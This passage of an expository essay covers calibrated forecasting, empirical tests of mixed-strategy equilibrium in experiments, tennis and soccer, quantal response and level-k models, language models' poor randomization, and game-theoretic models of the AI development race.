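Prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events, might have a similar effect. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that they are most likely to be self-fulfilling when there is no rival signal, such as a poll or an expert consensus, and most likely to be self-defeating when a favourite's supporters think victory is certain and stay at home, or when the other side mobilizes in response. Its examples include the market-implied chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June 2024, which fell from about 50 percent to 19.4 percent in a day after a high inflation figure. This shows how quickly a price responds to news, but not that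 the price affected the Fed's decision.

One line of research requires that everyone can foresee the outcome. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, consider games in which players take turns and see every earlier move. In one, Peter can trust Mary or refuse, and refusing gives both 0. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In the usual analysis she would cheat, so he refuses. Fourny and his colleagues instead assume that Mary believes Peter has foreseen her choice. If she were going to cheat, Peter would have known and refused, so she cooperates and he trusts her.

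They prove that games of this kind have exactly one such outcome, so a published forecast of it would be self-fulfilling. The argument depends on Mary reasoning this way even after Peter has trusted her, when she could take the 2. The argument doesn't cover the pursuit, where each man moves without seeing the other's choice.

### The forecaster and the rainmaker

An analyst who doesn't know the game or everyone's payoffs can still try to be right on average over many forecasts. Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30 percent of the days for which they gave a 30 percent chance of rain. Calibration error is the average gap between each forecast used and the frequency of rain on the days it was given, weighted by the number of those days.

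The statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes showed in 1985 that a forecaster who follows a definite rule can always be made to fail this test. Suppose it rains whenever she puts the chance of rain below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. Her calibration error is then at least 50 percentage points, however long she continues and however much she learns. She is in Holmes's position, with a hostile "rainmaker" in place of Moriarty.

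In a 1998 paper, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that the same solution works. A forecaster who draws her forecasts at random can be calibrated whatever the weather. The rainmaker may know the whole record and the forecaster's odds, but has to choose the weather before seeing which forecast she has drawn.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple way to keep forecasts calibrated. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10 percent. She has forecast a 40 percent chance of rain on 100 days, and it rained on 46 of them, 6 more than forecast. She has forecast 50 percent on another 100 days, and it rained on 47, 3 fewer than forecast. She now picks 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3, so that the expected excess and shortfall cancel: 1/3 × 6 = 2/3 × 3.

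Her record then worsens by almost the same small amount whether it rains or stays dry. We can measure the error by squaring the excess or shortfall for each forecast and adding up the squares. This total rises by an average of 0.7 if it rains and 0.6 if it stays dry. If she had simply said 40 percent, rain would have raised it by 7.6, and if she had simply said 50 percent, a dry day would have raised it by 3.3. A refined version of this procedure keeps the long-run error to at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, which is 5 percentage points in this example.

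Sergiu Hart found a shorter proof in 1995 and wrote it out in full in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart 2022). The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game in which the rainmaker's payoff is the forecaster's calibration error.

1. Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any odds it uses. Each day she can calculate the true chance of rain and round it to the nearest 10 percent.
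2. On days when she says 70 percent, the true chance is between 65 and 75 percent. Over enough such days, luck will move the observed frequency by no more than another 5 points, so her error is at most 10.
3. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker. The game has a finite number of days and forecasts, so the minimax theorem applies, and it doesn't matter which player has to commit first.
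4. So she has a single mixed strategy that keeps the expected error to 10 points against every rainmaker, including one whose strategy she doesn't know.

Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for one point. The proof doesn't show how to construct the strategy. Hart recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because its result "cannot be true".

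Hart's bound lets the total error over T days grow like T to the power 2/3. Yuval Dagan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a slightly smaller power is possible, and Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit figure, about 0.6629. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the total error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500. Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee a power below about 0.544, or a total of about 1,800. The best possible power is still unknown.

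### If the players read it first

All these guarantees fail if the rainmaker can see the day's forecast before choosing the weather. Anyone who publishes a forecast to the people it is about faces this problem. Randomizing protects the forecaster, as it protects Holmes, only while the draw is secret, and publishing reveals the draw.

Foster and Hart avoid this by relaxing the test. Ordinary calibration scores forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 percent separately, while "continuous" calibration pools forecasts that are close together. A forecaster facing the rainmaker can then alternate between 49.9 and 50.1. It rains every time she says 49.9 and never when she says 50.1, so it rains on half of the pooled days, matching her average forecast of 50 percent. This again fills a jump, here the rainmaker's switch from rain to no rain, but with two neighbouring forecasts instead of a mixed strategy. Because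 the method doesn't depend on secrecy, she can publish each forecast in advance.

We now know fairly precisely how large this method's calibration error can be. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) describes a 2025 procedure that uses no randomness and works for every possible sequence of outcomes. After T days, we would have to change its forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 to make them perfectly calibrated. Over a million days, that is an average of at most about 0.2 percentage points per forecast. Ji and Gu proved, partly with ideas from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, that no forecaster can guarantee a total that grows more slowly than √T. Their rainmaker makes rain more likely when it has already rained more than predicted, so a forecaster who tries to correct her past errors has to move her forecasts further from 50%.

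Foster and Hart argue that the relaxed test does decision-makers little harm, because the choice hardly matters when a forecast is close to someone's threshold. This is true only if the reader responds gradually. Suppose the analyst switches between forecasting a 39.9 and a 40.1 percent chance that Holmes goes to Dover, using the lower figure on 40 percent of journeys. At 39.9 Moriarty goes to Canterbury and Holmes to Dover, and at 40.1 they do the reverse. Holmes goes to Dover on 40 percent of journeys, so the forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated once pooled. But the men never meet, and Moriarty averages −20 instead of 40, the same as if Holmes could see his draw.

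Suppose instead that Moriarty's probability of going to Dover rises steadily from 0 to 100 percent as the forecast rises from 35 to 45. Holmes then goes to Dover when the forecast is below 41, the point at which Moriarty's probability reaches 60 percent. The forecasts settle around 41, and Moriarty averages about 40 again. Foster and Hart prove more generally that if all the players respond almost optimally to published forecasts that are continuously calibrated, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium in most periods. With randomized forecasts that pass the ordinary test, their average play is only guaranteed to approach a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices need not be independent.

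### Calibrated and uninformative

The forecaster who hedges between 40 and 50 percent looks only at her own record, not at the sky, and chooses the forecast that will harm that record least. Foster and Hart therefore call the method "backcasting". If it rains every second day, someone who always gives a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who correctly gives 100 and 0 percent on alternate days. Only the second helps people decide whether to take an umbrella, and telling the two apart requires scoring each forecast individually.

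Of 107,962 forecasts to which FiveThirtyEight gave a 10 percent chance, 9 percent came true. Foster and Hart think this is unsurprising because calibration is so easy to achieve, though they don't suggest that the site was hedging. If Holmes drew from his hat in a long series of pursuits, an analyst who had never heard of game theory could arrive at 40 percent by keeping a tally. His calibration would not show that he understood why Holmes chose at random, or that he could predict what would happen if the payoffs changed.

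Publication makes the problem worse, because people's reactions can make an uninformative forecast correct. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can still learn to publish calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if those reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. To show what can go wrong, he describes an event whose probability is one percentage point higher than the published forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point lower when it is above 50, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and a figure just above it is right on average, but tells people only that the event is about as likely as not.

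If she published 0 percent instead, the event would happen one time in a hundred. She would be slightly miscalibrated, but her average squared error would be 0.01 instead of 0.25. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering rather than learning, because she lowers her error by changing what happens. An analyst whose reputation depends on accuracy would therefore have a reason to publish an extreme forecast that readers' reactions would make true.

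## How closely does real play match the predicted frequencies?

The equilibrium gives two testable predictions about Holmes in the pursuit. Over many journeys, he goes to Dover about 40 percent of the time, and his past journeys don't help anyone predict the next one. If he went to Dover on two of every five journeys in a fixed pattern, he would pass the first test but fail the second. Researchers have applied both tests to students playing for small sums of money and to athletes in championship competition.

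### A card game for nickels

In 1987 the game theorist Barry O'Neill published an experiment with a card game. Two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and each shows one card at the same moment. The first player wins if both show the joker or if they show different number cards. Otherwise the second player wins. In the only equilibrium, both players show the joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent of the time. If the second player does this, the first player wins 40 percent of hands whichever card she shows, because her joker wins only against a joker and each of her number cards wins only against the other two numbers. The winner of each hand got a nickel and the loser got nothing. With only two possible results, a player's attitude to risk can't affect how he should play.

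Twenty-five pairs of players each played 105 hands, without changing opponents. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) lists the results for all fifty players. On average, the first players showed the joker 36 percent of the time and the second players 43 percent, close to the predicted 40. Individual rates varied much more, from 16 to 72 percent. Fourteen of the fifty players fell outside the range of 30 to 50 percent, compared with about two expected by chance.

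The player who showed the joker 72 percent of the time gave his opponent a chance to exploit him, but she showed the joker only a third of the time. She won 83 percent of the hands in which she showed it and 21 percent of the others, for a total of 44 wins in 105 hands. If she had shown the joker every time against the same cards, she would have won 76.

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found less support for the theory than he had. Players' choices depended strongly on their own earlier choices, and in several cases on the opponent's earlier moves. Brown and Rosenthal took this to mean that the players didn't believe their opponents were playing the minimax odds, since past moves are no use against someone who is. The players also didn't get closer to those odds with experience.

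Walker and Wooders tested whether each of the fifty players won equally often with the joker and with the number cards, as the indifference condition requires. Ten failed at the 5 percent level, where chance would account for two or three. Fifteen failed the test for random order, nearly all because they switched too often between the joker and the other cards. People trying to produce a random sequence tend to do this, and psychologists had documented the habit by the early 1970s.

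The equilibrium forecast of how often players would show the joker was good for the whole group but poor for any one pair. The players themselves could have made a better forecast for their pair by looking at the last few hands.

### Serves at Wimbledon

O'Neill's players may simply have been beginners. Walker and Wooders compare them to someone who has learned the rules of poker in a few minutes and sits down at a table in Las Vegas. To test people who had spent their lives on one game, Walker and Wooders chose professional tennis players, who have to keep the receiver guessing about the direction of the serve.

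Walker and Wooders treat each point as a small zero-sum game. The server picks a side, and the receiver leans towards one side at the same moment. The numbers below, which Walker and Wooders made up to resemble their data, are the server's chances of winning the point.

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Server goes left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Server goes right** | 73% | 49% |

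In equilibrium the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, the server serves left 53 percent of the time, and the server wins 65 percent of points in either direction. An observer of a real match can't calculate the equilibrium odds, because nobody knows the server's chance of winning for each combination of serve and lean, and nobody can see which way the receiver leans. But if the receiver is using the equilibrium odds, the server must win equally often on both sides, and an observer can check that from a videotape. This tests the receiver's play, because the receiver's odds make the server indifferent between the two sides.

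Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves from ten long matches, nearly all of them finals of major tournaments. They grouped the serves by match, server and side of the court, which gave 40 groups. Overall, servers won 64 percent of points when they served to the left and 65 percent when they served to the right. The two rates differed significantly in only one of the 40 groups, where chance alone would produce about two such differences. In that group, from the 1995 US Open, Pete Sampras won 20 of 33 points serving left to Andre Agassi and 22 of 26 serving right.

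Walker and Wooders's sample of ten matches is small, so their test could miss real departures from equilibrium. If every receiver had leaned left half the time instead of two thirds of the time, the server would have won 68.5 percent of points on one side and 61 percent on the other, and their simulation showed that the test would have missed this difference 42 percent of the time. Choosing long matches may also have biased the results toward the theory, since a match may be long partly because both players are playing well.

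The tennis players did worse on the test of order. They changed direction too often, as O'Neill's players had, though not by as much.

### Half a million serves

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the study with ball-tracking data from 3,172 professional matches played between 2005 and 2009, which yielded 465,262 serves after cleaning. This table shows the server's success rate on first serves. The deuce court is the right-hand side, where every game begins, and the ad court is the left.

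| | First serves | Points won, serving left | Points won, serving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, deuce court | 118,843 | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Men, ad court | 107,455 | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| Women, deuce court | 57,978 | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Women, ad court | 52,908 | 56.6% | 56.0% |

Averages over thousands of matches can hide differences that cancel out, so Gauriot and colleagues also tested each combination of server, opponent and side of the court separately. For each group of serves, they calculated how surprising the split of wins between left and right would be if the true chances of winning were equal. If the theory is right, these measures of surprise should be spread evenly over their whole range. They had to devise a new version of the test, because the one Walker and Wooders used would reject even a true theory when there are thousands of groups with only about thirty serves in each.

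For men the spread was almost exactly as predicted. The test would usually have detected receivers who leaned left 65 percent of the time instead of the predicted 66.7 percent. For women the result on first serves was borderline, but it became clear when Gauriot and colleagues split the data by the receiver's world ranking. Only the higher-ranked half of the women equalized the server's chances. They conjecture that men who return serve badly lose too quickly to reach the main courts, where the cameras were. Women's serves are slower, so a player with a weak return can still win by outplaying her opponent in the rally.

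Both men and women switched serve direction too often for the order of their serves to be random. For a player who serves left and right equally often overall, the probability that a serve to the right is followed by another to the right is about 42 percent for men and about 34 percent for women. An analyst who always assigned a 50 percent chance to each direction would be well calibrated for such a player, but could forecast better by looking at the previous serve. Higher-ranked men were less predictable in this way than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no difference among women.

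This habit is easy to spot, but it may survive at this level partly because it does the server little harm. In the illustrative game above, if a receiver knew that the next serve had a 58 percent chance of going left and leaned left every time, the server's chance of winning the point would fall only from 65 to about 64 percent.

### The case against the champions

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, come to the opposite conclusion about the very best players. They used point-by-point records compiled by volunteers and made three changes to the earlier method. They counted serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction. They let a server's chances depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went, since repeating a stroke may make it more accurate or easier to return. And they measured how each choice affected the server's chance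 of winning the service game, whereas earlier studies had looked at the single point. The last change matters because small advantages on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 percent of games.

Measured this way, the serve directions were not equally good. They calculated each server's best plan against the opponent's existing play, and it beat the server's actual choices in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and surface they examined. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his share of service games won against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent, and that Djokovic could have raised his against Nadal from 83 to 93.7 percent.

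These figures need caution because Anderson and colleagues assume that the receiver carries on as before. If Nadal had the same chance of winning every point, his improvement would mean winning about 71 percent of points instead of 59, which Djokovic would surely notice. The researchers advise players against adopting the plans, which name a definite direction for each situation and would soon become known to the receiver. They also calculated mixed plans that are harder to detect, and these gained less but still beat the players' real choices. No one has tried any of these plans on court.

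The two tennis studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Gauriot and colleagues show that, over a match, neither side of the court is generally better to serve to. Anderson and colleagues find that some directions are better at particular scores and after particular serves, and that players miss this because they misjudge their chances. Both findings can be true if the gains and losses in different situations roughly cancel. Anderson and colleagues also weaken the test of whether serve order is random. If repeating the last serve changes a server's chances of winning the point, then some pattern in the directions is part of the equilibrium. This argument doesn't apply to O'Neill's players, whose cards were the same on every hand.

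### Penalty kicks

A soccer penalty is an even cleaner contest, because the ball reaches the goal so fast that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. But a given kicker takes few penalties and rarely faces the same goalkeeper twice, which weakens the test.

Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose addressed this in 2002 by working out which predictions should still hold when kicks by many different people are combined. They collected all 459 penalties from three years of the top French and Italian leagues. As their model predicts, kickers shot at the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. Of the 27 kickers who had taken at least five penalties, five had success rates that differed significantly by direction at the 10 percent level, compared with about three expected by chance. Gauriot and colleagues, who summarize the study,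 call this weak evidence against the theory.

*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) used 1,417 penalties and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least thirty. Only two of the kickers scored significantly more often on one side. The paper also found that players' choices did not depend on their earlier ones, which makes them the only professionals discussed here who passed both tests. Penalty takers may find the second test easier than servers do, because they can go weeks between kicks, while servers have only seconds between serves and may be influenced by where they last aimed.

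Small samples still limit what these results can show. If a kicker who takes thirty penalties scores 90 percent of the time on one side and 70 percent on the other, a test at the 5 percent level would miss the difference more often than not. Palacios-Huerta's method also treats all the goalkeepers a kicker faces as one player.

### Does the skill travel?

Professionals who have learned to be unpredictable might also be unpredictable in a game they have never seen. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, had professional soccer players and college students play zero-sum games in a laboratory, starting with a two-by-two game structured like a penalty kick. They reported that the professionals played very close to equilibrium, with equal payoffs from each action and no pattern in their sequences of choices, while the students were far from it.

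In 2010, Levitt, John List and David Reiley tried to reproduce this result with American professional soccer players, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and students, but none of the groups came close to the minimax frequencies.

*Does Experience Teach?* (Wooders, 2010) reexamined the original data and found that the professionals' frequencies changed during the session. A player who used an action too often in the first half tended to use it too rarely in the second, which brought his total closer to the equilibrium odds than random draws would have brought it. In these respects, the students' play was closer to the theory than the professionals' play.

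His finding suggests that a player can aim for the right totals without playing randomly, so a forecaster who saw only the totals would overestimate how well players mix. Since Levitt, List and Reiley failed to reproduce the result, there is little reason to think that skill at mixing is a general talent. The tennis players seem to have learned the particular contest they play every week, probably from opponents who punished their mistakes.

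### When the payoffs change

All these tests keep the payoffs fixed, but analysts often want to know what will happen if the payoffs change. In a mixed equilibrium, as in the pursuit, changing only one player's payoffs should not change how often that player chooses each action.

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested the predicted frequencies in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), using a version of matching pennies that people played once. The payoffs are in cents, with the row player's first.

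| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff of 80 for Top and Left, first to 320 and then to 44. The column player's payoffs stayed the same, so the row player should choose Top half the time in all three games.

| Row player's payoff for Top and Left | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
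|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

When the stakes are equal, the theory predicts play very well. When one action offered row players a possible prize of 320, almost all of them chose it, and when the prize was 44, almost all avoided it. Column players seem to have expected this, and their choices came fairly close to the prediction, though perhaps for a reason that has little to do with making row players indifferent.

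Practice reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Jack Ochs ran a similar experiment in 1995 in which players repeated the same game many times. When one of the row player's two prizes was nine times the other, row players chose the action with the large prize roughly 60 percent of the time instead of the predicted 50 percent. Column players were predicted to choose the action that allowed the large prize 10 percent of the time, but they chose it about 25 percent of the time.

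This is a more serious failure for a forecaster than the excess switching. Someone who used the equilibrium to predict how players would respond to a larger prize would have expected no change in the row player's behaviour and missed the main effect.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed an alternative in 1995 that keeps the idea of equilibrium and gives up the idea that players never make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but they don't always choose the best. Each player also correctly expects the other's mistakes. In the most common version, the odds of choosing one action over another are

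P(Top) / P(Bottom) = e^(λ × [expected payoff of Top − expected payoff of Bottom]).

The number λ measures how precisely players respond to differences in payoff. If λ is 0, they ignore payoffs and choose at random. As λ grows without limit, mistakes disappear and play approaches a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. The noise can also represent players' private reasons for their choices, like the small bonuses Harsanyi used to purify mixed strategies, though these reasons need not be small.

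Take the game with the prize of 320 and let λ be 0.05 per cent, so that an advantage of 14 cents doubles the odds of choosing an action. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top 82 percent of the time and the column player chooses Left 22 percent of the time. We can check this:

1. If Left has a probability of 22 percent, Top pays the row player 101.6 cents on average and Bottom pays 71.2. The difference of 30.4 cents gives odds of e^1.52, or about 4.6 to 1, which is 82 percent.
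2. If Top has a probability of 82 percent, Right pays the column player 72.8 cents and Left pays 47.2. The difference of 25.6 cents gives odds of e^1.28, or about 3.6 to 1, against Left, which leaves it with 22 percent.

The larger prize now makes the row player more likely to try for it, as it did in the laboratory. The column player can't fully offset this effect, because he too makes mistakes and chooses Left more often than he should.

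| Advantage that doubles the odds | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 35 cents | 83% | 37% |
| 14 cents | 82% | 22% |
| 3.5 cents | 62% | 13% |
| None needed (Nash equilibrium) | 50% | 12.5% |
| *Observed by Goeree and Holt* | *96%* | *16%* |

If both players are equally precise, the model predicts Top at most about 85 percent of the time, whatever the value of λ, so this version explains the direction of the effect and most, but not all, of its size.

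Giving the two players different values of λ, or changing the form of the noise, could close the gap, but this makes the theory harder to refute. An analyst who can choose any distribution of mistakes after seeing the results can make quantal response equilibrium fit practically any frequencies in a single game. The theory predicts play only if the analyst fixes the form of the noise in advance, for example by estimating λ in one set of games and using it to predict another.

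### Level-k reasoning

In level-k models, players respond optimally to their expectations, but those expectations need not be correct. A level-1 player responds to a starting guess about the other player's choice, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. Suppose the starting guess in the game with the prize of 320 is that the other player is equally likely to choose either action.

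- A level-1 row player expects an average of 180 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom, and chooses Top.
- A level-2 column player expects Top, and chooses Right.
- A level-3 row player expects Right, and chooses Bottom.

If most row players stop at the first step and most column players at the second, Top and Right will be by far the most common choices, as they were. The same reasoning correctly predicts Bottom and Left when the prize is 44. In this experiment, level-k reasoning does better than quantal response equilibrium and uses simpler arithmetic. With a prize of 80, though, a level-1 player is indifferent, and the model doesn't explain why the results were so close to one half.

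As in the pursuit, the answer depends on the starting guess. Schipper and Zhou point out that the model doesn't explain where this guess comes from, and that any rationalizable action is a level-1 choice for some guess. Every action in a game like matching pennies is rationalizable, so an analyst who picks the guess after seeing the results can explain any choice. Schipper and Zhou therefore think it crucial for an experimenter to fix the guess beforehand. They also admit that they don't know how the levels relate to how people actually think, and would prefer the name "level-k best response".

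Level-k reasoning suits people who are playing a game for the first time, but it fits tennis badly. A receiver who always used the same number of steps of reasoning would lean the same way every time, and the server would soon notice.

### Letting a network find the pattern

Researchers can use machine learning to measure how much these theories leave unexplained. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson, Enke and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions by people playing over 2,400 computer-generated matrix games for the first time. They trained a neural network to predict the choices, and it was more accurate than the leading theories of strategic behaviour, so the theories were missing predictable patterns in how people play.

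A neural network alone doesn't explain people's choices, so Zhu and colleagues modified theirs to resemble the older models, with noise in people's responses and limits to how far they reason about the other player. They found that people's responses were noisier, and that people reasoned less well about others, when the payoff table was more complex. An estimate of λ or of a typical level of reasoning from one game may therefore not hold in another.

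The network's advantage depended on having thousands of similar games to learn from, with known payoffs and players who had no chance to practise. This result doesn't show that a network would beat the equilibrium forecast in professional tennis, where men's win rates are already almost exactly what the theory predicts.

### Can a language model toss a coin?

A language model seems well equipped to play a mixed strategy. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software that runs it then draws a word at random according to those probabilities. The question is whether the probabilities match the equilibrium frequencies.

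Language models often fail to choose randomly, according to *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (Peter West and Christopher Potts, 2025). The paper compares base models, which have learned only to continue text, with aligned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The tasks included picking random numbers and playing rock, paper, scissors and a game of hide-and-seek. The aligned models favoured 7 when they were supposed to pick every number with equal probability, and in some game situations they became almost completely predictable. Models that scored better on ordinary benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks. Further training seems to concentrate the probabilities on a few favoured answers, which is useful for answering questions but very bad for hiding, because an opponent can predict the choice.

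These models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently. In a 2024 study of games whose only equilibrium is mixed, Alonso Silva found that language models did much better when they could run code and the prompt encouraged them to do so. They did well on familiar games but worse on slightly altered versions, which suggests that they were partly recalling textbook answers. The fifty-fifty answer for matching pennies, for example, is wrong when the payoffs are unequal.

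A model that can run code can use a short program to solve the equations and draw the number, so it does not have to rely on its own judgment of what looks random.

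## What do game-theoretic models of the AI race predict?

Companies and governments that develop AI also have to predict one another. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Each man's best move depends on what the other does, as it did for Holmes and Moriarty, but Hassabis and Amodei gain nothing by surprising each other.

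Game theorists usually model the AI race as a contest between two firms or two states that can go fast or hold back. Few of these models give probabilities for each action. Most either predict a definite action or have several stable outcomes, and the theory doesn't determine which one will occur. Forecasters who use them therefore face the problem of equilibrium selection, as in the stag hunt, more than the infinite regress.

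### Accelerate or hold back

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that diverts resources from managing risk.

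The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance of being first falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. The table shows one country's average payoffs when A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4.

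| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the baseline** | 6 | 4 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating gives the country a payoff 2 higher than keeping to the baseline, whatever the size of c, because the country loses c either way. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating adds 2 to the country's payoff but subtracts c.

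When c is below 2, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. Each ends up with 6 − c, although both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an analyst can publish "both will accelerate" without giving either country a reason to act differently. When c is above 2, "both will accelerate" is still a consistent prediction, but so is "both will keep to the baseline". For other payoffs, the threshold for c is (½ − x)(A − B), the average gain from racing ahead of a cautious rival.

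Repeating the choice can add a second stable outcome even when c is small. Suppose c is 1 and the countries choose again every year until one of them builds AGI, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year. Until then, they earn the same at either pace. Each country stays at the baseline unless the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. A country that accelerates first gains 2 if AGI arrives that year, which is worth 0.2 on average. If AGI arrives later, both countries are accelerating by then, and the country loses 1. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if each country can see the other's pace, but mutual acceleration is stable too.

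A second RAND paper is more pessimistic about repetition. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds destabilizing "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear when the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. Repetition encourages restraint in one RAND model and discourages it in the other, so neither result holds in general.

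### When the rival is certain to race

The cost c has no effect on a country whose rival is already accelerating. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory on this point. Two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V. The one that deploys first pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gets all of V. Otherwise disaster costs both states D. The average payoffs are

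- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better when πV exceeds I. If I is 1 and π is 0.8, a state will deploy once V passes 1.25, whether the loss from disaster would be 20 or 20 million.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to be above 6.25 when D = 20. Tan calls the range between the deployment threshold of 1.25 and this figure the "suicide region". If V is 3, for example, the leader loses 2.6 on average and the follower loses 4, so each state would rather cause the danger than wait for the other to cause it. Raising D to 100 extends the region to 26.25 but leaves the deployment threshold unchanged.

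States that distrust each other's safety work deploy even sooner. Suppose each state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. With D = 20, deploying first reduces a state's expected loss by 2, which is more than the investment cost, so it would deploy even if the system were worth nothing.

Tan's threshold comes from an indifference condition, as the odds in the pursuit do, but this condition fixes a value of V instead of a probability. At V = 1.25, both states are indifferent between leading and following, so the condition doesn't determine which state will deploy.

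The cancellation depends on leaving out the case in which neither state deploys. If V is 3 and both wait, neither suffers the loss of 2.6 or of 4. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, and says his own model applies once the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. That situation corresponds to the right-hand column of the RAND table. Tan's prediction is definite because his model assumes which equilibrium the players are in.

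Firms can also race at an expected loss in models where they choose how much to spend on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Analysts can use results like these to forecast how budgets will shift when the market changes, without giving odds on any firm's next move.

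### Why the race does not cycle

The pursuit keeps cycling because only one of the two men wants to match the other's choice. In a race, both sides usually have more reason to build if the other is building. When that is true and each of the two sides can only build or pause, there is always a stable pair of definite choices.

1. If neither side gains by building while the other pauses, mutual pause is stable.
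2. If one side does gain by building alone, it gains even more when the rival builds too. It therefore builds whatever the rival does.
3. The rival then chooses its best response to a certain builder, and neither has a reason to change.

The condition can fail. Suppose a laggard gives up when the leader sprints, and the leader relaxes when the laggard gives up. Once the leader relaxes, the laggard rejoins the race and the leader sprints again, so the game has the same structure as matching pennies.

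In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for a frontrunner and a laggard but find no such cycle. Each state either races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, or joins a moratorium. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Which outcomes are stable then depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the system, and how uncertain the technology is. They sort the possibilities into four "worlds".

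| World | Stable outcome | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | The cost of losing control is very high |
| Preemption | Both race | The states are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Only the frontrunner finds the risk too high |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each would pause if sure that the other would |

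In three of the four worlds, an analyst who knows the payoffs can predict the outcome. The world of trust has two stable outcomes, and Roussel and colleagues state that their framework shows which outcomes are stable but does not predict what a rival will play. They think a moratorium is becoming more likely, but they base this on polls and public statements that show growing fear of losing control. The forecast therefore depends on which world the states are in and on what their leaders believe about it.

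### Racing and pacing

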